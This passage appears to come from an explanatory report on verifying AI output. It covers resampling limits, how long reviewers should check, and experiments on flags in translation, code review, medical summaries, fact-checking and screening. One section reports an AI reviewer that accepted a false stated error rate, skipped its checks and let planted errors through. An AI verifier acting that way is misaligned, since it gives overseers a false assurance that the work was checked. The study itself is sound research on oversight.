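Filtering also needs more than one candidate to choose from. Iyengar studied an AI agent's attempts to fix software faults. With one attempt per fault, submitting every attempt solved 32.5% of the faults. Discarding attempts that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some good fixes and there was no second attempt to use instead.

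### Asking again until the verifier accepts

A program can filter a tool's answers without human help. It runs the verifier on each answer and queries the tool again whenever the verifier rejects one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that no number of attempts can make up for a weak tool if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

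Suppose a tool is right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 20 correct answers and 8 wrong ones pass. The first answer to pass therefore has a 20 in 28 chance of being correct, or 71%. A rejection doesn't improve the odds of the next attempt, so this chance is the same whether the program needed one attempt or a thousand. If p is the share of answers that are correct and f the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, then

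share of accepted answers that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

More attempts only make it more likely that an answer passes the verifier. The program delivers a correct answer 20% of the time with one attempt, 58% with five and 69% with ten, but no number of attempts can raise this above 71%. Reaching 95% with the same tool would require a verifier that accepts no more than about 1.3% of wrong answers instead of 10%.

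For a verifier with no false alarms, the average number of accepted answers a person has to read for each correct one is the reciprocal of the filtering formula. If 71% of accepted answers are correct, that number is 1.4. Asking the tool again can reduce the number of bad answers people see, but somebody still has to check every answer that passes.

The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. When difficulty varies, a program that passes on a later attempt is less likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on short programming tasks. The model wrote a correct program 87% of the time on 58% of the tasks, and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests rejected 75% of wrong programs. A program that passes on the first attempt therefore has an 84% chance of being correct. If the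 first program fails the tests, the task is probably one of the hard ones, and a program that passes on the second attempt has only a 58% chance of being correct. On the third attempt, the chance is 42%.

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect directly, using the standard tests for each task as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. When wrong programs did enough harm, it was best not to use the model at all. The models are old and the tasks are small, so these numbers may not hold for newer models or larger tasks, but the limit applies to any verifier that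 accepts some wrong answers.

Asking the verifier several times doesn't necessarily raise the limit. Iyengar had language models judge answers to two sets of questions, and compared a single judgement with the majority of nine. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers. With 64 candidates per question, the share of questions for which the system chose a correct answer rose by 4.8 percentage points. On a set of competition mathematics problems, using nine judgements made almost no difference. A third of the wrong answers there were each accepted by at least six of the eight judging models, so a majority vote usually confirmed the mistake. Voting raises the limit only if it increases the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers relative to the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

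### How long should a reviewer keep looking?

In these calculations, every check has a fixed length, but people often decide for themselves how long to look. Their choice matters because checking can take most of the time in AI-assisted work. In Lijo's recalculation of figures from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a version that GPT-5 had written in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed them all would work at most 3.6 times as fast as without the model.

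In his October 2026 preprint, Lijo, an independent researcher, models how long a reviewer should spend on a draft by adapting the theory of searching for a hidden object. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and that the error takes κ minutes to find on average. After V minutes, the chance of having found it is 1 − e^(−V/κ). With κ = 5, this is 63% after five minutes and 86% after ten, so each further minute is less useful than the one before. An error found in review takes R minutes to fix, and one that escapes adds c minutes of work later.

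The reviewer should continue as long as another minute of checking prevents more than a minute of expected later work. Solving for the point where the two are equal gives

best checking time = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to fix and ten hours to deal with if it escapes, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. A draft with a 10% chance of an error is worth checking for about 12 minutes, and one with a 50% chance for about 20. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes of checking, as long as the rate stays above q†.

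The rate of escaped errors stays at 0.85% throughout this range. A better tool leaves fewer errors in the draft, but the reviewer also stops looking sooner, and the two effects cancel. A better tool therefore saves time but doesn't make the final work more accurate unless its error rate falls below q†.

Making errors easier to find improves accuracy. If a verifier's flags halved the time needed to find an error, q† would fall to 0.42%. For drafts with a 10% error rate, the reviewer would spend about 8 minutes instead of 12 and let through half as many errors. Faster checking doesn't always shorten the review, because drafts near the threshold that the reviewer would previously have accepted unread can become worth checking.

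### What over-trust costs

If a reviewer using the formula believes that a tool with a 10% error rate is wrong only 1% of the time, they spend less than a minute on each draft, about 12 minutes less than a colleague who knows the true rate. But they let through ten times as many errors, in 8.5% of drafts. When the harm from those errors is counted in minutes, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. A reviewer who instead thinks the error rate is ten times higher than it is wastes only about 7 minutes.

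These numbers depend on strong assumptions. A draft has at most one error that matters, the reviewer never raises a false alarm, and repairs never introduce new errors. The reviewer also decides in advance how long to check, and minimises total time, including time spent later on escaped errors. Reviewers may not do that if someone else has to deal with those errors. If an escaped error took up only one hour of the reviewer's own time, q† would rise to 10%, and it would make sense for them not to check the drafts in this example at all.

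The exact formulas also fail if the time needed to find errors follows a different pattern. Lijo tried two alternatives, one in which the easiest errors turn up early and the rest take much longer, and one in which the chance of finding an error grows as the reviewer continues. The logarithmic rule failed in both. Escapes also stop being constant if the reviewer stops at the first error. They fall from 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong to 0.60% when 30% are. The model also doesn't fit a task with a complete checklist. An analyst who has looked up all nine figures in the brief has nothing left to search, so there need not be any errors that escape because further searching isn't worth the time.

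Under all these changes to how errors are found, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate will still check no more than they should, and usually less. They will also let through at least as many errors as they would with an accurate estimate. Lijo's two-analyst example fits this, but the model doesn't show how much real people over-trust their tools.

### Testing the model on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked briefs containing nine figures each, like the analyst's. Some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if the chance that a brief contained an error was above 4.5%.

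When the instructions gave the true error rate, the average number of lookups rose with that rate, as the model predicts. But hardly any individual reviews followed the formula, and 96% used either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, three in four reviews used no lookups, and at 10% or higher every review used all nine. Partial checks would have been useful, since a reviewer limited to one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and one limited to three caught 48%.

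In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The AI reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and an error got through in 22.5% of the 40. None got through when the instructions gave the true rate. Based on the times given in the instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later work. Every missed error came from a review that never looked up a line that would have exposed it. Adding a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified but still checked nothing.

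The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It is also a narrow test of AI reviewers, with one model, planted errors and costs written into the prompt, so it mainly measures whether the model calculates correctly from the numbers it is given. It does show that a wrong number in a prompt can stop a verifier from checking for errors it is able to find.

In the same experiment, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no planted errors, and a program that compared every figure with the filings found none wrong. If each brief counts as an independent audit, the error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence, which is under the 4.5% at which a full check pays for itself. About 67 clean briefs would have been enough to show that the rate was below 4.5%. Skipping the review would have been reasonable at these prices, but only for drafts of the same kind from the same model.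 Lijo notes that treating all 140 briefs as independent is generous, because many of them came from the same sets of filings.

### Errors in food-assistance payments

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover part of the cost of benefits. The error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. States can reduce errors by having experienced staff check cases before the money goes out, but they don't have enough staff to check every case.

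Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways of choosing what to check:

- **Flags only.** A language model compares the documents in every case with the caseworker's entries and flags possible mistakes. Staff check the flags and nothing else.
- **Ordinary review only.** A statistical model ranks cases by risk. Staff start with the riskiest and search chosen parts of each case, such as earned income.
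- **Flags plus ordinary review.** Staff check all the flags, then search the cases that have none, starting with the riskiest.

The errors came from real government audits, but no language model read any case files. Chohlas-Wood instead assumed that a model would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be right. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that staff would need five minutes per flag and would correct 80% of the real errors flagged, while an ordinary search of one part of a case would take ten minutes and succeed half the time.

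In the simulation, 26 states and Washington, DC, started at or above the 6% limit. The table shows how many of these 27 each method could bring below it, and how the answer changes with the kinds of error that the language model can detect:

| Method | Main assumptions | Fewer kinds detectable | More kinds detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only | 19 | 14 | 27 |
| Ordinary review only | 25 | 25 | 25 |
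| Flags plus ordinary review | 26 | 25 | 27 |

For flags alone, this assumption mattered most. A language model can notice that a caseworker copied the wrong wage from a payslip, but it can't find income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, so spending more time on flags won't correct that error. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of flags while the state was still above the limit. In California, they could get below the limit in about a tenth of the time that ordinary review needed. The model's reliability at flagging visible errors mattered less. Lowering it from 80% to 60% reduced the number of successful jurisdictions from 19 to 17, and raising it to 100% increased the number to 21.

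Flags still saved a great deal of work when staff also searched unflagged cases. Where both methods reached the target, ordinary review alone typically took about seven times as much work as the combination. That ratio fell to 2.8 if ordinary reviewers' searches succeeded 80% of the time instead of 50%. Under the combination, staff did not search flagged cases for other errors, which kept Washington, DC, just above the limit. Searching those cases too would bring DC below the limit, but in most other places it increased the work needed to reach the target.

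Chohlas-Wood kept the share of correct flags at 80% throughout the simulation. At five minutes per flag, staff would spend just over six minutes on flags for each real error flagged. If only 30% of flags were correct, as in the 1,000-result example, they would spend nearly 17 minutes. That is equivalent to keeping the share at 80% but raising the time per flag to more than 13 minutes, beyond the simulation's maximum of ten. At ten minutes, ordinary review alone still cost 4.2 times as much as the combination, so flags with many false alarms might well remain worthwhile, but the saving would be smaller than the main result suggests.

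## Do reviewers find more errors, or work faster, when errors are flagged?

Chohlas-Wood's simulation relied on assumptions about how quickly and how well staff deal with flags. Experiments can measure both. Most of the experiments described here tested highlighting. People who saw flags often caught somewhat more errors, but there is little sign that they worked faster.

### Translators with highlighted words

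Many professional translators now correct machine translations, a job called post-editing. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested whether highlighting suspect words helps them. In the main task, 24 professionals corrected the same English texts after a machine had translated them, half working on Italian versions and half on Dutch. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, about 6,800 words in all. Each translator worked in one of four conditions:

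- **No highlights.**
- **Trained model.** XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had marked, chose the highlights.
- **Uncertainty.** The highlights showed where the translation model itself was unsure.
- **Human consensus.** Three other professionals had corrected the texts beforehand, and the highlights showed what at least two of them had changed.

Human consensus was meant as a best case, to show how much translators could gain if automatic highlights became as good as human ones.

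Translators differ greatly in speed, so Sarti and colleagues first timed everyone on a short warm-up. In each language, they then assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator to each condition. This made the comparison fairer, but with only three people per group, one unusual translator could change a result. Afterwards, everyone corrected a few more texts without highlights as a personal baseline.

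No type of highlight made editing systematically faster. Editing time depended much more on the translator and the passage. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time with both factors included, but only 41% without them.

The effect of highlights on speed also depended on the type of text. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower with them than without, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, some by a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, whereas they can fix a clumsy phrase in a post quickly. If so, some of the extra time on the biomedical texts went to useful checks.

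Sarti and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about how highlights affected speed in Italian. Its text reports that highlights made translators significantly faster, but the coefficients in its model of editing time point to longer times. Longer times would fit the amount of editing, since translators with highlights changed between 12% and 16% of the text, compared with 5% for those without. In Dutch, translators with highlights changed less of the text than those without (9% to 11%, compared with 14%). Sarti and colleagues think cultural factors may play a part, although the baseline in each language depends on the habits of only three people.

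### Did the highlights find errors or just prompt edits?

Translators changed highlighted text at least twice as often as other text. The highlights may have marked real errors, or translators may have felt they ought to change anything highlighted. To separate these explanations, Sarti and colleagues took the highlights from each condition and checked whether translators who had never seen them changed the same words. The table shows how much of the highlighted text each group changed.

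| Highlights | Italian, seen | Italian, not seen | Dutch, seen | Dutch, not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | 37% | 18% | 26% | 28% |
| Trained model | 28% | 14% | 24% | 28% |
| Uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| Random words | – | 6% | – | 16% |

Translators who saw no highlights still changed the highlighted words more often than random ones, so the highlights pointed towards real problems. But in Italian, translators who saw the highlights changed about twice as much of the highlighted text as those who didn't. Some of the extra edits may have fixed errors that the other group missed, and some may have been unnecessary.

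The Dutch translators changed about as much of the highlighted text whether or not they could see the highlights. The published ratios imply that those who saw the highlights changed about 6% to 8% of the remaining text, while those who didn't changed 11% or 12%. The highlights may have led translators to leave unmarked words alone, and so served partly as triage.

The human-consensus row also shows how much professionals disagree. At least two out of three translators had changed the highlighted words, yet a new translator who didn't see the highlights changed only 18% to 28% of that text. The counting method explains part of the gap, because a highlight covers a whole word but a correction may change only its ending. Even so, a translator given the best available highlights would have disagreed with many of them.

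### Planted errors and final quality

Other professionals scored a random sample of 148 passages before and after editing. Editing greatly improved the translations in every condition, and scores differed little between conditions. Counts of individual errors showed a clearer benefit from the human-consensus highlights in Italian, but the differences in Dutch were small.

The best evidence that highlights help comes from 13 serious errors that Sarti and colleagues planted in the translations. One turned "No significant differences were found" into its opposite, and another replaced one enzyme's name with a different enzyme's. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than those without. That is at most two or three extra corrections per translator, but in a medical text a missing "no" could do more harm than dozens of clumsy phrases.

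The translators mostly didn't notice this benefit. Most said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Only one of the translators who worked with the human-consensus highlights said they made the work faster and easier.

Shenoy and colleagues had concluded from an earlier experiment that automatic highlights were not yet accurate enough to save translators time. But in the human-consensus condition, even highlights made by professionals helped little more than automatic ones, which casts doubt on that explanation. Better verifiers may not be enough to make highlighting useful.

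A likely reason is that post-editors have to read every sentence against the original anyway. A highlight shows them where to look, but in a twenty-word sentence the harder part is deciding whether the word is wrong and thinking of a better one, and they still have to do that.

### Comments on code

A programmer reviewing code can spend a long time looking for an error, so a verifier could save more time. It can also explain the suspected error. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer and comment on particular lines.

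In one example, a user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT flagged the check because someone could get around it by giving another directory a similar name. A reviewer can confirm this quickly, since a file in "/safedir2" would pass.

Training relied on planted bugs:

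1. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once, so that the bug was not too easy. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly.
3. The contractor compared three reviews written by models with their own description of the bug. They rated whether each review caught the bug, and whether it invented problems or raised trivial ones.
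4. Another model learned to predict these ratings, and training rewarded the critic for writing reviews that this model rated highly.

Contractors who know where the bug is can tell whether a review found it, but otherwise they may not be able to tell a correct review from a plausible one. When McAleese and colleagues trained the critic without the planted bugs, it did much worse in automated tests.

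McAleese and colleagues also asked contractors to review code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about fifty minutes per review, but they caught fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT or even ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

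In the assisted condition, contractors started with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

McAleese and colleagues compared the resulting reviews on code in which other contractors had earlier found a bug. Contractors with CriticGPT's help missed fewer serious problems than contractors working alone, but no fewer than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than unaided contractors' reviews.

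This fits how contractors used the comments. Deleting a comment can remove an invented bug but can't reveal a real one that CriticGPT missed. Much of the contractors' work had become checking CriticGPT's comments, and they must have let some false alarms through, because the assisted reviews still contained more invented and trivial problems than unaided ones.

CriticGPT could also write longer or shorter reviews. For each answer, a program generated 28 candidate reviews, scored them, and gave each a bonus for every passage it commented on. Raising the bonus produced longer reviews, which contained more real bugs but also more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which length would help reviewers most.

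They also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had already rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, other contractors read the answer with the critic's comments. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that it had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without comments, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

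The critic clearly found problems the first contractor had missed, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much its comments helped. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which were probably already worse than average. About three-quarters of its flags did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

The programs in these experiments were short, and the critic is now more than two years old. The comparisons also covered only the content of the reviews, so they don't show whether comments save a programmer any of those fifty minutes.

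As in translation, a verifier for code can also highlight the parts the model was unsure of, but the model may be unsure only because several options are equally good. Vasconcelos and colleagues studied this kind of highlighting for AI code completions in *Generation probabilities are not enough* (2024).

### Omissions in medical summaries

If a summary leaves out a patient's allergy, there is no wrong word to highlight. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that highlights sentences in the source, such as a hospital record, that seem important but that the summary doesn't seem to cover. It separately highlights sentences in the summary that the source doesn't support.

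CARE scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to have left it out, then flags sentences that score above a threshold on both. Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds using documents in which the language model GPT-5 had labelled the omissions. They chose thresholds that, with 95% confidence, would leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unflagged on average. This guarantee depends on new documents resembling those used to set the thresholds and on GPT-5's labels being correct.

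Keeping this promise can require flagging much of the source. CARE flagged 29% of the sentences in a collection of doctor-patient conversations and 62% in a collection of hospital records. Its published recall and the number of omissions imply that about 35% of the flags were correct for the conversations and 70% for the records. The record summaries had left out so much that flagging most of the source was often correct, but a clinician who has to read 62% of a record saves little reading.

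Three clinicians then reviewed summaries from these two collections in a small randomised experiment. They highlighted important missing content and edited the summary in 37 reviews with CARE's flags and 38 without. Without flags, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. With flags, either the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged 79.0% of omissions. Reviews took 11.3 minutes on average with flags and 11.4 without.

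The 79.0% counts an omission as covered if CARE flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The published figures make it possible to break down the omissions in the reviews with flags:

| | Share of omissions |
|---|---|
| Flagged by CARE and highlighted by the clinician | 38.0% |
| Flagged by CARE only | 18.7% |
| Highlighted by the clinician only | 22.3% |
| Neither | 21.0% |

The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of the omissions (the sum of the first and third rows), 9.9 percentage points more than without flags. Most of the rise from 50.4% to 79.0% therefore came from counting CARE's flags. All three clinicians highlighted more omissions with flags, but their gain was not statistically significant, even in a one-sided test (p = .08).

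The third row is encouraging because it shows that clinicians kept looking for omissions that CARE had not flagged. The second row is harder to interpret. Clinicians may have seen no need to highlight a sentence that was already flagged, or may have disagreed that it was important. When two clinicians independently labelled omissions in a sample of the conversations, their agreement with each other was only 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Their average agreement with GPT-5 was 0.66.

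The flags made no clear difference to the edited summaries, which are all that the patient's next doctor will see. Clinicians did not score these summaries, but Bedi and colleagues checked them automatically and found that editing had reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without flags. Clinicians also edited unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not CARE had flagged them. The experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect, but it shows that a verifier's recall can be a poor guide to the quality of the finished work.

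### Evidence without a verdict

These experiments changed the verifier and the way it presented its findings at the same time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) kept the verifier the same and varied what people saw. Participants, who were recruited online and not chosen for fact-checking skill, judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate.

The verifier, built at Google DeepMind, split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured its confidence by the share of runs that gave that verdict.

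Jain and colleagues first used the verifier for triage. On all 1,918 sentences, the verifier was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of several participants was right 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the verifier's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the verifier 60.5%. Giving people only those sentences, about 15% of the total, and accepting the verifier's answer on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

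They then tried to help people with the difficult sentences. Ten groups, averaging 72 participants each, worked either without help or with different parts of the verifier's output. Accuracy improved significantly only when participants saw search results and selected quotes without the verifier's reasoning, verdict or confidence. This raised individual participants' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

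The reason is clearer when the sentences are split by whether the verifier's verdict was right. The quotes raised participants' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right, and made little difference when it was wrong (64.0% with quotes, 61.5% without). A verifier can reach the wrong verdict from useful evidence, and people who saw only the evidence could judge for themselves.

Participants who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the verifier was right, reaching 84% to 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People also did worse when they saw a wrong verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly worse when they saw a wrong verdict alone.

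Two groups received weaker help. One saw search results without selected quotes, and the other saw two arguments for opposite verdicts. Neither did better than the unaided group when the verifier was right or worse when it was wrong, so participants may have ignored the help.

In a further round, Jain and colleagues collected more judgements from people who saw the quotes, to allow a majority vote. Using these votes for the 280 difficult sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again, whereas the 89.3% came from unaided participants in the first round.

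Practice seems to have mattered later. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of participants, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. On the difficult ones, quotes no longer gave a significant benefit, and participants who saw the reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those without help. An organisation that tests flags on new staff could therefore get a different result if it tested the same people again a few months later.

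### Flags that a reviewer can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers a reason for results like these. Many researchers had expected people to make better decisions when an AI system explained its advice, but experiments gave inconsistent results. Fok argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, so describing how the system reached its answer is not enough.

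A quote from a reliable web page passes this test because the reader can compare it with the sentence. CriticGPT's comment about the directory name also passes. A confidence score of 65% fails because it gives the reader nothing to check, and a plain highlight fails because it marks a word without indicating what might be wrong with it. Reasoning can also fail if the reader can follow every step but would have to redo the research to find out whether the steps are true.

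Fok also argues that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever explanation is given. For example, a clinician checking one of CARE's flags can quickly confirm that a summary leaves out a sentence from the record, but must then judge whether the sentence was important enough to include. Professional translators also make such judgements, and disagree about whether a phrase needs changing. Flags are probably more useful when the reviewer has a factual question to settle, such as whether a translation has dropped the word "no".

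But a flag that is easy to check may still not help. The quotes in Jain and colleagues' experiment were presumably just as easy to check in the later round, when they no longer helped. With practice, participants may have become good at finding the same evidence themselves. A flag can save a reviewer effort only if it supplies something they would have missed or taken longer to find.

### When the flag suggests an answer

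Sarti and colleagues propose combining highlights with suggested edits, which would show the translator why a word was marked. *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) takes up this combination for post-editing. *IntelliCAT* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) also presented a system that highlighted suspect words and offered alternatives. Its users worked 52.9% faster than when they translated from scratch. That figure includes the benefit of starting from a machine translation, so it doesn't measure how much the highlights or suggestions added.

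A suggested correction saves the reviewer from thinking of one, but it is also easy to accept without checking. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied suggested answers on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They collected judgements from 416 people and counted the most common answer among three people as the group's answer.

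Some people saw up to three answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without confidence scores, to make people less likely to defer to the model's top answer. Others worked with Gemini, which divided each question into smaller ones and answered the ones it was confident about. People in this group could edit Gemini's answers and had to fill in any that were missing.

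Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the divided questions. But these averages hide a large change in which questions people got right:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| List of answers, questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Divided questions, questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On questions that the models got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the list of answers and 11.5 points with the divided questions. But people with help agreed with the model more often, which made them worse at catching its mistakes. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, for example, unaided groups recognised 89.7% as unsafe, compared with 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the divided questions.

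Listing alternative answers did not prevent this. On the questions about lying, when the model's top answer was wrong but the list contained the right one, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, less often than if they had chosen at random. The wrong answers may have come with persuasive reasons, or people may have been prone to the same mistakes as the model.

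These results are weaker evidence about flags than the other experiments. Participants saw answers to questions rather than marks on work they were reviewing, and Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons do not show that the help caused the changes. On some tasks, the models used to measure question difficulty could also search the web, while the assistants could not. But the pattern resembles what Jain and colleagues found when they showed people a verdict with its reasoning.

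If a verifier suggests a different revenue figure for the analyst's brief, it would be safer to also show the line of the filing that the new figure came from, with its heading and period. The analyst could then quickly see if the verifier, like the tool before it, had taken its figure from the wrong column.

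## What do reviewers do when flags are wrong or missing?

If a verifier takes a revenue figure from the wrong column of a filing, the mistake does no harm as long as the analyst notices it. Researchers have tested how often people notice such mistakes by giving them tools and verifiers whose mistakes the researchers had planted or already knew about. In several of these experiments, people did worse with a faulty verifier than with none.

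### Calculators programmed to be wrong

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students an on-screen calculator that added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. For 1,994 − 1,942 it showed 60 instead of 52, and for 6,766 ÷ 12 it showed 648 instead of 563.83. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they typed the calculation in again or overrode the calculator with the right answer. Of the students who used the calculator, 20 of 94 (21%) did this on the subtraction and 8 of 109 (7%) on the division. Some of the others may have had doubts and carried on anyway, but only 4 of 120 students reported any suspicion at the end. Lack of ability doesn't explain this, because 97.5% of students with a working calculator got the subtraction right.

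Larger errors were easier to spot, but not always. In a second experiment, the calculator added 120% to the correct answers, more than doubling them. When the subtraction came to 114, 53 of 87 users became suspicious (61%), but only 16 of 110 did on the division (15%). Half the students saw the subtraction as a question about a grandmother's age, and the others saw only numbers. The concrete wording made suspicion more likely in this experiment, but not in the first. Students who scored well on a maths test were more suspicious in both experiments.

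Making the calculator wait four seconds before answering, which might have encouraged students to estimate, had no significant effect. LaCour and colleagues offered a third group the chance to win a $5 gift card for good performance. These students did better on the maths test than earlier groups but were not significantly more likely to notice the calculator's errors.

If the analyst's brief gave a half-year revenue figure instead of the quarterly one, the number would be about twice what it should be, an error about as large as the calculator's larger ones. An analyst might notice it at once if they know the company, but probably not otherwise.

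### Spelling and grammar checkers

Dennis Galletta and colleagues asked students to correct a one-page business letter in Microsoft Word, about half of them with its spelling and grammar checker switched on. The letter contained equal numbers of errors the checker flagged, errors it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out") and correct phrases it flagged. Government Technology reports the results for 33 undergraduates. Without the checker, students with high verbal scores made 5 errors on average, and those with lower scores made 12.3. With the checker, the averages were 16 and 17.

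The checker helped students, mainly the weaker ones, fix the errors it flagged. But both groups also followed false flags and spoiled correct text, and the stronger students left about twice as many of the unflagged errors uncorrected as they did without the checker, which shows that being good at a task doesn't protect people from a verifier's errors. The harm would be smaller in everyday use, because an ordinary letter wouldn't contain so many of the checker's mistakes.

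### Mammograms without prompts

Some breast-screening software places prompts on a mammogram where there may be signs of cancer. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) chose cases that one such program handled badly. Of the 60 cases, 30 were cancers. The program had missed 20 of these, placing no prompts on 9 and prompting only the wrong places on 11. Twenty professional readers saw the cases with the program's prompts, and 19 others saw them without. The table shows how often they made the right decision, which was to recall women with cancer for further tests and not to recall healthy women.

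| Type of case | Readers with prompts | Readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, prompt in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no prompts | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with prompts | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no prompts | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers without prompts. It was still wide (33% versus 54%) after Alberdi and colleagues excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the films.

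They had not planned the comparison in advance, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers without prompts recalled more women of every type, including healthy ones, so they may have been more cautious. Extra caution could explain part of the difference, but probably not why it was about twice as large for the unprompted cancers as for the others.

The readers with prompts had used the same program in an earlier trial, in which it missed about 30% of cancers rather than two-thirds. Of the ten who completed a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion in both trials. Five found its prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

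### Persuasive explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people recruited online to judge whether claims were true. People had written the claims to be hard to check, and ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) judged 78% of them correctly. Each participant saw the claims with one kind of help or none. The table shows the participants' accuracy:

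| What participants saw | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Participants were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. Explanations would therefore look better in a test that measured only speed and average accuracy. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed anything was wrong.

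Reviewers who did reject a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One explanation described the claim that a man had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York as false, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York.

A better model would raise average accuracy but might not remove this problem. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people would be more accurate on average with explanations than with passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time, but they would still accept about two-thirds of its mistakes.

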